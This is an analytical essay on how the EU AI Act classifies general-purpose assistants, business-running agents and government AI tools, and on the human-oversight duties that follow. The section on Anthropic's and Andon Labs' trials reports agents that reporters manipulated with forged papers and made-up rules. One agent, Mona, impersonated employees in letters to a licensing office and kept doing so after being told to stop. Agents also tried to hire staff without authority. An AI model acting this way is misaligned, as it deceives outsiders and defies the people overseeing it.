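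If the vendor has not excluded the listed uses, the assistant is already high-risk, so Article 25(1)(c) does not apply and an employer that does the same thing is only a deployer. The employer's legal position therefore depends on the vendor's sales material, which the employer may never have read closely.

| How the vendor sells the assistant | Class as sold | Position of an employer that adopts it for ranking CVs | What the vendor owes |
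|---|---|---|---|
| For any office task, without exclusions | High-risk | Deployer | All provider duties, including Article 14 |
| Exclusion in the terms, recruitment examples in the advertising | High-risk | Deployer | All provider duties, including Article 14 |
| Listed uses excluded in all materials, conversion into a high-risk system ruled out | Not high-risk | Provider and deployer | No provider duties for the ranking system and no duty to help the employer |
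| Listed uses excluded as sold, but customers may adapt the system | Not high-risk | Provider and deployer | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |

It is unclear how much an employer must do to modify a tool's intended purpose. Data Protection Report, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's blog, treats using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose as enough. On that reading, a recruiter who uploads one batch of CVs could make the employer a provider. But the intended purpose is what the provider specifies in its materials, and a recruiter who enters a single prompt has not specified one. Using the tool against the vendor's instructions looks more like misuse, which does not change its intended purpose.

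The case for a modification is stronger if the employer writes the assistant into its hiring procedure, gives recruiters a standard prompt or configures an agent to do the ranking. Under this narrower reading, however, an employer could avoid a provider's duties by keeping the practice informal, although applicants would face the same ranking. An authority therefore has a reason to prefer the strict reading. Neither reading makes clear whether an employer takes on a provider's duties when its recruiter ignores a company ban. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are to explain in more detail when each part of Article 25(1) applies.

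### What the vendor must give the new provider

When an employer becomes the provider in this way, the vendor stops being the provider of that particular system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate. Under the Digital Omnibus version, as summarised by Gardhouse and colleagues, the vendor must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the high-risk requirements, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The employer needs all of this to comply with Article 14. For example, it can't tell its reviewers which errors to look for if it doesn't know where the assistant tends to fail.

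The duty does not apply if the vendor has "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt its system into a high-risk one. With this exception, the duty rarely applies to vendors of general-purpose assistants. A vendor that has not excluded the listed uses is already the provider of a high-risk system under paragraph 12, so no customer replaces it under Article 25(1)(c). If the vendor has excluded them in all its materials, it will usually qualify for the exception. The duty still matters for vendors that exclude the listed uses from the product as sold but let customers build on it, and for makers of narrow products such as translation software, who may have said nothing about high-risk uses.

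An employer that ignores a clear exclusion therefore takes on the provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them. It could add some controls, such as holding every message to an applicant until a recruiter releases it, but it could not see why the assistant ranked people as it did or stop the vendor from replacing the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if a high-risk agent's behaviour drifts untraceably, it cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. To comply, most employers in this position would have to stop using the assistant to rank applicants. That is a reasonable outcome for applicants, but it depends on employers knowing that the rule exists.

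### Who fixes the purpose

Commentators disagree about whether the vendor or the user determines the purpose of a general-purpose system. DLA Piper says that the user defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense" by choosing the specific use, and may take on provider duties under Article 25. Taken literally, this conflicts with Article 3(12), under which the provider sets the purpose before anyone uses the system. It works better as a description of Article 25(1)(c), under which a customer who sets a new purpose becomes the provider. DLA Piper also says that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which leaves the first decision with the vendor.

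Data Protection Report also emphasises the user's responsibility, but it treats the user as becoming a provider, which fits the definition. Gardhouse and colleagues start with the vendor. They read the draft as making general-purpose systems high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits their purpose across all relevant materials. They welcome this as much-needed clarity, but say it is still unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated intention to how customers actually use an agent. On that question they cite a 2025 article by Rolf Schwartmann and Kai Zenner about how the Act regulates general-purpose applications along the value chain, so the doubt predates the draft.

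Under paragraph 12, an authority may look past a disclaimer and consider everything the vendor publishes, but the Commission does not provide for classifying the vendor's product by what customers do with it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), another law firm's commentary, seems to go further, warning that a mismatch between a system's described purpose and what it does in practice will not protect the provider. Freshfields is more cautious than the Commission about the presumption itself, writing that the purpose "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses, where the Commission writes "will be deemed".

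On the reading closest to the text, the vendor sets the system's purpose through all its materials when it sells the system, and a customer can later set a new one. Actual use then matters mainly as evidence of the purpose. If the vendor publishes a case study about a customer that shortlists applicants, or its sales staff demonstrate how to do it, that use becomes part of how the vendor presents the system. Paragraph 12 does not address a vendor that sees from its usage data that thousands of customers rank CVs but never mentions it.

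### The Council's rule of 2022

An earlier version of the Act did address general-purpose AI systems, in Articles 4a to 4c. The Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted that version as its negotiating position, or general approach, in December 2022. Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. The Commission would first have had to adapt these requirements to general-purpose systems through implementing acts, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force.

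Article 4c exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to believe that people might misuse the system. A provider that detected misuse or was told of it had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more.

Paragraph 12 resembles the Council's rule, since under both a general-purpose system is not high-risk if its provider credibly excludes the listed uses. But the Council started from what a system could do, while the Commission starts from how the vendor presents it. The Commission is stricter about wording, because the exclusion must be consistent across instructions, advertising and contracts. The Council was stricter about conduct after the sale, and its text would have required the vendor with the revealing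 usage data to act. Paragraph 12 also differs in applying the ordinary high-risk rules to high-risk general-purpose systems, with no adapted version.

The final Act omits Articles 4a to 4c. The legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament records, and left general-purpose systems to the ordinary classification rules and Articles 25 and 75. Opponents of paragraph 12 could argue that the Commission is using a guideline to revive a rule that the legislators dropped. This argument is strongest against the sentence on feasible uses, which is closest to the Council's "may be used". It is weaker against the rest of paragraph 12, which interprets a vendor's own statements, as Article 3(12) requires.

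The Commission's 2025 consultation covered the interplay between intended purpose and general-purpose systems, as quoted in the response from Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation. BSA warned at that stage against treating all flexible or multi-use AI as inherently high-risk. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that, after the draft guidelines appeared, business groups complained they could bring too many systems, including general-purpose AI, into the high-risk class.

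*General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, a Substack post by abeldantas, disputes that account of the draft. It argues that industry's objections misstate the Commission's paragraph 12, and that the separate track for general-purpose models does not exempt them from the rules for high-risk uses. This seems right on the text. Under paragraph 12, capability alone does not make a system high-risk, because a vendor can avoid that classification by clearly limiting its product.

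DIHK's complaint is more surprising because its members include companies that buy these assistants as well as companies that sell them. If the Commission weakened the presumption, more assistants would start outside the high-risk class, and more buyers would risk becoming providers under Article 25(1)(c). The guidelines are still a draft, so the Commission might still drop the disputed sentence.

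### If the vendor accepts the high-risk class

A vendor that wants to sell to recruiters can accept that its assistant is high-risk, but it would be wise to name the listed uses it supports and exclude the others. If its materials set no limits, the presumption covers more than recruitment. The assistant could also be used to mark exams, assess benefit claims or score borrowers, and the vendor would have to show that it meets the Act's requirements for each of these purposes.

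Even then, testing would be difficult. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy presupposes a clear standard for a correct result, which many agent tasks lack. They also report that agents' performance varies sharply between tasks, which researchers call "jaggedness". An assistant that drafts excellent emails may therefore rank applicants poorly, so the vendor has to test it on ranking specifically.

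Article 14 then also appears to cover the assistant's unlisted functions, such as preparing a budget. Article 6 classifies whole systems, and Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, without limiting this to its listed uses. The stop function and monitoring tools would therefore have to be available when the assistant works on the budget.

The required measures could still be much lighter for such work, because Article 14(3) scales them to the risk and the context of use. For a newsletter, the ability to read and discard the draft is probably enough. The employer's duty is less clear, because Article 26(2) requires it to assign overseers to a high-risk system and does not mention individual functions. Requiring a trained overseer for every email would be absurd, so authorities will probably expect overseers mainly for the listed uses. The draft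 guidelines do not address this question.

Article 14 covers the budgeting function of an assistant that also ranks CVs but not an agent sold only for budgeting, even though the budgeting work and its risks may be identical. The difference comes from how the vendor packages the product.

A vendor could avoid this by selling a separate recruitment product and relying on the rule for separable functions in paragraph 76. A recruitment edition with its own interface and configuration might qualify as a separate system if the vendor put it into service independently of the assistant. A vendor that only added a "recruitment" button to the same assistant would find it hard to argue that the rest is separable.

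The range of functions also complicates the vendor's paperwork. Nannini and colleagues group agents by what they do and match each group to the laws that apply to it. In their scheme, recruitment agents are high-risk, finance agents may be if they assess creditworthiness, and research agents that search and summarise documents do not trigger Annex III. One office assistant can do all of this work. The paper advises providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The vendor cannot complete this inventory if customers can connect the assistant to any software they like, so it would have to restrict those connections or assess them in advance.

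### If the vendor excludes the listed uses

The vendor's other option is to clearly exclude the listed uses in all its materials. It then has no duty under Article 14 for the assistant, and an employer that respects the exclusion has none under Article 26. AI literacy duties still apply, as do transparency duties where people interact with the assistant, and the developer of the underlying model has separate duties. None of these duties requires the vendor to let a person stop the assistant while it pays invoices or edits company records.

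Paragraph 12 also concerns only how the vendor describes its product. The Commission does not require the assistant to refuse to rank CVs, or the vendor to look for customers who use it that way. Built-in refusals would make an exclusion more credible, especially if the vendor's other materials are ambiguous. A vendor that only changes its documents will still avoid most of the compliance cost, and probably the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2).

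This gives vendors a strong reason to exclude the listed uses unless recruiters or banks are important customers. Many will probably leave those markets to specialist products. Applicants could benefit if employers switch to software designed for oversight, but would lose out if recruiters kept using the general assistant unofficially. An employer that does not realise it has become a provider is unlikely to tell applicants about the assistant or appoint anyone to oversee it.

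For all other office work, oversight depends on product design, contracts and company rules. Many customers will want approval steps before an assistant spends money or contacts a client, and vendors have a commercial reason to offer them. But the employer may switch these steps off without breaching Article 14 or Article 26.

Vendors have until December 2027 to choose. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says this date is fixed whether or not technical standards have been published, and advises companies not to count on another postponement.

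### Who supervises the vendor and the employer

Article 75 divides supervision of general-purpose systems between national authorities and the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. In the 2024 text, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system, such as an assistant, if the same provider developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise assistants built on another company's model. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have made the Office the only supervisor of systems built on their provider's own model, except those connected to regulated products.

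Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that "can be used" directly by deployers for at least one high-risk purpose. This test is about capability, but it only determines how authorities work together and does not make any system high-risk. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaches the Act, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it and must inform the other national authorities. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that cannot obtain the model information it needs to investigate a high-risk system may ask the AI Office to enforce access.

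An employer that repurposes an assistant has usually not developed the model, so its national authority supervises it as the new provider. The AI Office, however, may be responsible for deciding whether the vendor excluded high-risk uses consistently enough. If the vendor did not, the assistant was high-risk from the start and the employer was only a deployer. A national authority investigating an employer for ranking CVs with the assistant would therefore first need to know how the vendor marketed it, and might need the AI Office's view before deciding who should have provided for oversight.

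## An agent that runs a company's operations

An operations agent receives a goal, such as making a profit, and decides for itself what to buy, how much to charge and whom to put on the Saturday shift, whereas an office assistant works on tasks its users give it. Annex III lists only a few of these decisions. Some companies have already put agents in charge of businesses and reported which decisions went wrong, although the businesses were tiny and their owners were looking for faults.

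### Project Vend

The best-documented trial is by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real businesses. They put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

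The first phase, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, lost money. Employees talked the agent, Claudius, into giving them discount codes and free goods. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a batch of metal cubes that Claudius bought and then offered for less than they had cost, according to a passage of the report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models and gave the agent customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius still could not pay for anything, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

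Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. It set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled under it. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Seymour Cash, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A company subject to Article 14 could not rely on such an agent for oversight, because the article requires natural persons to do it.

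The two agents also came close to breaking the law. They were ready to agree to a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire a staff member as its security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to employ anyone.

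The Wall Street Journal tried the same system in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025. The agent started with 1,000 dollars and could spend up to 80 dollars at a time without human approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Joanna Stern, the journalist who ran the trial, reports in an article republished by To Vima that within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and was more than 1,000 dollars in the red. A PlayStation costs several times the spending limit, so a person probably approved that purchase.

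One reporter got every price cut to zero by telling Claudius it was breaking a company rule, which the reporter had made up. Anthropic then installed the newer version with Seymour Cash, which worked until another reporter produced forged board papers suspending the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the papers. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, had filled up. The journalists were trying to break the system, so the losses are a poor guide to likely losses in ordinary trading, although some customers in most shops also lie.

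### Two businesses with employees

Claudius had no staff to manage, but Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of two businesses with staff. An agent called Luna has run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026, and another, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm, where the Act applies.

Luna received 100,000 dollars and an instruction to turn a profit. After about four months it had lost 62,000 dollars, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and answered 27 late arrivals with phrases such as "no worries". It had also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel.

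In August 2026 Luna recommended its first dismissal, of a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but did not apply it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reassess the worker. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

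In Stockholm, Mona chose the menu and the suppliers, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. One barista complains in Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations* that Mona contacts him outside working hours and overlooks his requests for time off. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins for the tiny café, and that on days when it missed the bakeries' deadlines, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

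Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, and did so again under a different name after the company told it to stop, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Business boomed at first, but by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

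Andon Labs' description of these businesses as controlled experiments would not exempt the café from the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, but expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions from that exemption. Mona already has a use on the high-risk list because it recruits people. Andon Labs is both its provider and its deployer, and will have both sets of duties from December 2027 unless the grace period for systems already in service still covers Mona.

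### Ten functions of an operations agent

If a company bought a separate system for each function, the European Commission's draft would lead to roughly the following classification.

| Function | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list decisions about goods |
| Stock control | Not high-risk | Tracks goods, provided nobody uses the data to rate staff |
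| Consumer pricing | Not high-risk, with an exception | Annex III lists pricing only for individuals' life and health insurance |
| Supplier contracts | Not high-risk | Judges the offer, provided it does not in effect judge a self-employed person |
| Budgets | Not high-risk | Divides money between departments and projects |
| Investment | Not high-risk | Compares projects or sites, though closures are a doubtful case |
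| Shift scheduling | Depends on the criteria and the effect | High-risk if it ranks workers by behaviour or significantly changes their regular hours |
| Task allocation | Depends on the criteria | High-risk if based on behaviour or personal traits |
| Staff appraisal | High-risk | Evaluates performance and behaviour |
| Dismissal | High-risk | Ends a work-related contract |

Six of the ten functions fall outside the high-risk class. Consumer pricing is one of them, even if the price changes by the minute. In a footnote to its example of a ride-hailing platform, the Commission accepts that a system may set passengers' fares without coming under point 4(b), as long as it does not structure or influence working conditions such as drivers' pay. On many platforms the fare largely determines drivers' pay, so a provider would have to show that the two are separate.

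### What point 4(b) covers

The last four rows depend on point 4(b) of Annex III. It lists systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of work-related relationships, promotion or termination. It also lists systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work. It covers freelancers and platform workers as well as employees.

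The European Commission reads "decision" broadly, as any act or omission attributable to the employer that materially affects a worker's contractual position or way of working (paragraph 258). A system also counts as making the decision if a person formally takes it but relies significantly on the system's output. Luna's recommendation to dismiss the late worker would therefore be covered in the EU, even though people reviewed it. An agent like Mona can also make a decision by omission. If it overlooks a request for leave and the barista has to work that day, it has in effect refused the request, and refusing leave is one of the Commission's examples of a decision on the terms of work.

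Those terms are the ones so fundamental that one side might not have agreed to the contract without them, such as pay, working time, leave and rest periods (paragraph 259). Everyday management below a threshold of significance is outside the list. For example, a system may assign desks, or set the time of a lunch break within a shift if the total break stays the same. Training is covered only if promotion, pay or keeping the job depends on it.

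Termination includes dismissal, redundancy and an AI-driven decision not to renew a fixed-term contract. The Commission looks at the effect here too. In one example, a tutoring platform suspends a tutor for a month when their score stays below four out of five for three weeks, and closes the account if the low ratings persist. This counts as termination because the tutor can no longer work there. A system that only reminds a manager that a contract is about to expire can qualify for the Article 6(3) filter, because the contract sets the end date.

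Whether the part on task allocation applies depends on the criteria the agent uses. Punctuality, response times, customer ratings and the rate at which someone accepts shifts all count as personal behaviour or traits. Availability, holding a forklift licence and distance from a delivery address do not, unless they serve as a proxy for something like nationality or ethnicity (paragraph 272). The Commission is concerned that workers given dull or badly paid tasks are less likely to be promoted later.

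Point 4(b) refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate", but the Commission treats either activity as enough if it is systematic, whether or not it affects pay or hours (paragraph 274). Systems that an employer uses only for safety or to protect property are outside the list. Luna manages its shop partly through security cameras. In the EU, a camera system used only to catch shoplifters would not be high-risk, but it would be if it also recorded when employees arrived. If it inferred employees' emotions from their faces, Article 5 would normally ban it.

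### Similar systems on either side of the line

The Commission illustrates point 4(b) with systems that do similar work but fall into different classes. One high-risk example is a scheduler at a retail or logistics company that ranks workers for each slot by punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and refused offers. The best-ranked workers get the most important shifts, and the others may get fewer hours and lower variable pay. The scheduler could not use the filter even for a narrower task, because ranking people by their behaviour is profiling.

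A scheduler that fills slots only by availability and licences falls outside the rule on personal traits, but its provider still has to check the rest of point 4(b). If the scheduler permanently moves a warehouse worker from days to nights because nobody else is available, it significantly changes the worker's regular hours, even though the criterion is neutral. The Commission's example of a system that assigns civil servants to posts supports the reading that a system using neutral criteria can still be high-risk. That system relies on test scores, seniority, vacancies and the candidates' preferences, and is high-risk because it determines their working conditions and careers.

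The same reasoning applies to pay. A ride-hailing platform's system is high-risk if it gives drivers a lower pay multiplier for poor ratings or slow rides. A food delivery platform's system is not high-risk when it tells couriers where it expects high demand, provided that they can ignore the tip without a penalty, the platform doesn't record who follows it, and their access to later work doesn't change.

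Corporate travel planning is outside the list for a similar reason. The system suggests cheap flights and hotels, and employees can book something else within the company's price limits. A parcel-tracking system is also outside the list, although it can reveal who put on the wrong label, because its purpose is to get parcels to the right place and it reports a deviation only to the employee in charge, who corrects it. The Commission adds that this applies only if the provider does not also intend the system for performance assessment.

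That last condition will be hard for an operations agent to meet. The Commission assumes that a worker can receive a warning that the employer does not see (paragraph 278). When the agent acts as manager, the software that detects the wrong label may also draw up next week's rota. Its provider would have to stop the staffing function from using the tracking function's records and be able to prove that it had done so.

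Agents that handle budgets and investments are harder to classify. For example, an investment agent might recommend closing a warehouse, and forty people might lose their jobs after the board agrees. Redundancy counts as termination, and that part of point 4(b) applies even if the agent assessed none of those people. But classification follows the intended purpose, and this agent's purpose is to choose investments. The Commission gives no example of this kind. The table uses the narrower reading, under which this agent is not high-risk, because the wider one would make almost any business planning tool high-risk. An agent that also drew up the list of people to dismiss would be high-risk on either reading.

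### When an operations agent is a safety component

The product route in Article 6(1) will rarely matter for an operations agent. It could cover an agent that stops a lift when a sensor reports a fault, but not one that orders spare parts for the lift. Annex III adds another route for utilities. Under point 2, an agent intended to protect a water or electricity network would be a safety component, but one that buys the network's pipes would not. Giving dangerous advice does not make an agent a safety component. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona was still not a safety component, because it was not part of the oven and nobody had assigned it to keep the oven safe.

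### One agent with listed and unlisted functions

A company is unlikely to buy a separate agent for each function. Fortune (2026) reports that in Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent recruits the staff and directs sub-agents for procurement, customer communication and logistics. The provider of such an arrangement can accept that the whole is one high-risk system or try to separate the staff functions from the rest. A provider that sells the agent as able to run any business, without excluding staff management, has in effect accepted that the whole is high-risk.

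If the whole agent is high-risk, Article 14 also covers its purchasing, pricing and budgeting, as it would cover the other tasks of an office assistant that ranks CVs. Oversight can be lighter for low-risk work, so a provider could reasonably decide that purchases don't need approval, even if some might waste money. In the newsroom trial, an overseer watching for unexpected behaviour would probably have noticed when every price fell to zero, but it is less clear that the Act would require anyone to watch the prices.

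Separating the functions means running a staff agent with its own configuration, controls and overseers, and an operations agent, outside the high-risk class, for everything else. Under the Commission's rule on split systems, this works only if the operations agent contributes nothing to decisions about staff, which depends on what it passes to the staff agent. If it passes on till records that show which barista made mistakes, it contributes to an evaluation and is part of the high-risk system. If it only forecasts how many baristas the café needs on Saturday and the staff agent decides who works, the forecast can probably stay outside the high-risk system. The Commission does not discuss such a case, and an authority could object that cutting the number from three to two always means somebody loses a shift.

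If the two agents are cleanly separated, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to the operations agent. If that agent then cuts the wage budget by a tenth, the staff agent's overseer can change whose hours the staff agent reduces, but has no authority under the Act over the cut itself. Most providers will probably still prefer separation, because it limits the documentation and the conformity assessment to the smaller system.

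This matters mainly because the agent can harm people outside the company. Owners have good reason to supervise spending, and Anthropic kept payments in human hands without any law requiring it, but owners have less reason to guard against harm to outsiders. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes. Willison considers it unethical to take up people's time in this way without their consent, and wants a human to check outgoing actions that affect others. The disclosure duty in Article 50 now limits impersonation, but it would not stop an agent from sending the police an invented drawing. If the staff functions are separate, Article 14 does not require anyone to look at the drawing first.

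## AI that drafts policy and allocates public resources

Government decisions about budgets, suppliers and rules usually affect many more people than a company's do. *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, a MIR Online article about Albania's AI "minister" for procurement, states that the Act treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. But Annex III lists only particular public uses, such as assisting judges, granting benefits and examining asylum applications. A housing ministry would need trained overseers for an agent that ranks applicants for a flat, but not for one that drafts the law on who may apply.

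### Courts and dispute resolution

Point 8(a) covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply that law to a particular case. The entry joins these two activities with "and", but the European Commission considers either one enough (paragraph 418). The entry also covers AI for arbitrators and similar bodies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, even if it binds only one of them, such as the trader in a consumer dispute.

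To be high-risk, an AI system used in court has to take part in legal reasoning. A system that analyses the facts of a case and suggests precedents meets this test, but a search engine that finds judgments by keyword does not. Software that drafts small-claims judgments is high-risk, while software that assigns cases to judges by workload and specialisation is not, because the Commission sees it as administrative support. Under Recital 61 of the Act, "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" in court, but the Act has no equivalent statement for legislation.

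A ministry's drafting agent is outside point 8(a), partly because a ministry is not a judicial authority. The Commission excludes even competition and data protection authorities when they act as administrative bodies, although they decide individual cases and can impose large fines (paragraph 411). Point 8(a) therefore covers an agent that helps a court review such a fine, but not an agent that drafts it.

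The other reason is that a bill does not apply the law to a concrete set of facts. An agent drafting a bill may have to interpret as much existing law as a judge's assistant would, but it does so to write a general rule. An agent that drafts a statute is not high-risk even if courts issue thousands of orders under it, though an agent that drafts one of those orders, say to pay 300 euros, is.

### Elections and referendums

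Point 8(b) covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, including whether they vote at all. Under paragraph 436, the influence must be the system's purpose, and its output must reach people directly. A system can be on the list even if it doesn't change any votes.

A campaign chatbot that tries to win voters' support for a candidate meets both conditions. So do systems that target political advertising and AI applications that recommend a party based on a voter's answers. The entry excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software that schedules rallies or predicts which donors will give again. The Commission also excludes systems that select the topics a campaign should focus on and systems that write slogans for party staff to review and publish.

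In recruitment, by contrast, putting a reviewer between the system and the applicant does not change the system's classification, because point 4(a), unlike point 8(b), does not depend on whether people see the output directly.

A ministry's drafting agent meets neither condition, because it produces a legal text that officials read. The government may hope that the reform wins votes, but the Commission requires a system to be intended to influence elections or referendums, not merely capable of it. A ministry chatbot that explains the reform to the public is also outside point 8(b), unless the ministry uses it to persuade people ahead of a vote. The Commission's example of a campaign chatbot includes winning support for a policy, so point 8(b) would cover a chatbot that promoted a pension reform before a referendum on it.

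Electoral law is a harder case. In paragraph 439, the Commission says that influencing an election's outcome can extend beyond voting to other stages, such as redrawing constituency boundaries. That suggests point 8(b) might cover an agent that proposes new boundaries for an interior ministry, but the Commission gives no example. The condition that people be directly exposed to the system's output also fits badly, since voters would receive a new constituency without seeing what the agent produced. The agent's purpose is a further obstacle, because an agent that only equalises the number of voters per seat is not intended to favour anyone, and few providers would document an intention to do so.

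According to paragraph 437, a general-purpose assistant is not high-risk under point 8(b) if it has sufficient safeguards, for instance if it replies that it cannot give voting advice or offers only neutral information about the election. Its classification therefore depends on how it behaves as well as on the vendor's documents, which decide the matter under the Commission's general test for such assistants in paragraph 12.

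### Three drafting tools

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws. Under the plan, a new Regulatory Intelligence Office will link federal and local legislation with court rulings and public services, and the system will suggest changes to the law. Annex III would not cover such a system in an EU country. Its use of court rulings would not change this, because it would not be helping a judge decide a case. It would be high-risk if the provider also offered it to judges for interpreting the law in pending cases.

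The UK government's tool Consult, also outside the EU, sorts free-text responses to public consultations into themes. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, in 2025, which drew more than 2,000 responses on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The UK government reported that the tool's results nearly matched those of officials. In the EU, Consult would not be on the high-risk list. It processes individuals' opinions, but it groups their arguments and does not assess the people themselves. The closest example in the draft is AI that sociological agencies use to collect and present information, which is outside point 8(b) if its only function is to inform.

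A consultation tool still influences policy, because ministers who cannot read 2,000 responses learn what the public thinks from the summary. If the tool merges an unusual objection from a small group into a broader theme, readers of the summary will not notice. The tool's rate of agreement with officials is a poor measure of this problem, since a tool can match them on all the common themes and still miss the rare one. Officials could catch some of these omissions by reading a random sample of responses, but Article 14 would not require this.

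The European Commission introduced its own assistant, GPT@EC, in 2024 to help staff draft and summarise texts. Using it to draft a directive is not on the Act's high-risk list. But the assistant is a general-purpose system, so under the Commission's own reading in paragraph 12, it would be high-risk if its instructions and other materials did not rule out using it to shortlist job applicants.

### Benefits and public services

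Annex III covers more of the government decisions that distribute money and services to people. Point 5(a) lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also applies to private companies that do this on an authority's behalf. A system that evaluates eligibility is covered even if it has no part in the final decision (paragraph 292). Eligibility includes how much a person receives as well as whether they receive anything.

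The Commission describes essential benefits as those people need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. Its examples range from healthcare and sickness benefits to childcare, social housing and help with energy costs. They include several kinds of system that only support an official:

- A system that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency, income and household size is high-risk. So is one that divides limited home-care hours among the people entitled to them.
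- A system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk even though a case handler then investigates, because the flag can delay or stop a payment.
- A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk. If it only supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, and the handler reviews them, it can be exempt.

Point 5(a) would cover a system that decides on housing benefit but not one that decides on tax relief, because the Commission does not regard tax remission as a benefit or service as such, even where it gives people financial support (paragraph 289). The entry leaves out companies' claims for reimbursement of costs, since it concerns natural persons. It also does not cover a system that only sends an application to the right office.

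The Commission's home care example shows the limit of the entry. Suppose a town buys 10,000 hours of care a month for 400 residents, an average of 25 hours each. An agent that moves five hours from one resident to another is high-risk. An agent that plans the town's budget might propose buying only 8,000 hours a month next year, which would cut the average to 20 hours. That agent would fall outside the entry because it would not have evaluated any individual resident.

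An authority would probably treat the budget agent as outside point 5(a), because the Commission writes throughout its draft about a natural person's application or eligibility, and all its examples concern individual cases. There is some doubt because point 5(a) covers systems intended to "reduce" benefits, and the Commission says that this wording includes all possible scenarios related to such decisions (paragraph 291). Someone could argue that a general cut reduces benefits as much as an individual one does.

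The draft applies the same boundary in education. Under point 3(a), a system that assigns pupils to public schools by address, siblings and available places is high-risk. The Commission treats the catchment areas and the number of places as inputs to the system. An agent that draws the catchment areas or proposes which schools to close does not assign pupils, so it is not on the list.

### Infrastructure

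Point 2 covers AI in critical infrastructure only if it is a safety component. The Commission adds that the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and that its user must be an entity that a member state has identified as critical under the EU directive on critical entities (paragraphs 184 and 190).

AI that controls fire alarms in a data centre, monitors water pressure or adjusts traffic lights to the traffic qualifies if such an entity uses it. The Commission excludes optimisation systems, such as those that predict the load on a network, forecast energy demand or analyse traffic to improve its flow, as long as they do not themselves control anything that affects safety. One of its examples is a system that forecasts imbalances in the power grid every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a fault in this forecast could mislead operators and market players,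 affect the grid's stability and cause supply problems, but still excludes the system because it sees no direct link between the forecast and potential harm.

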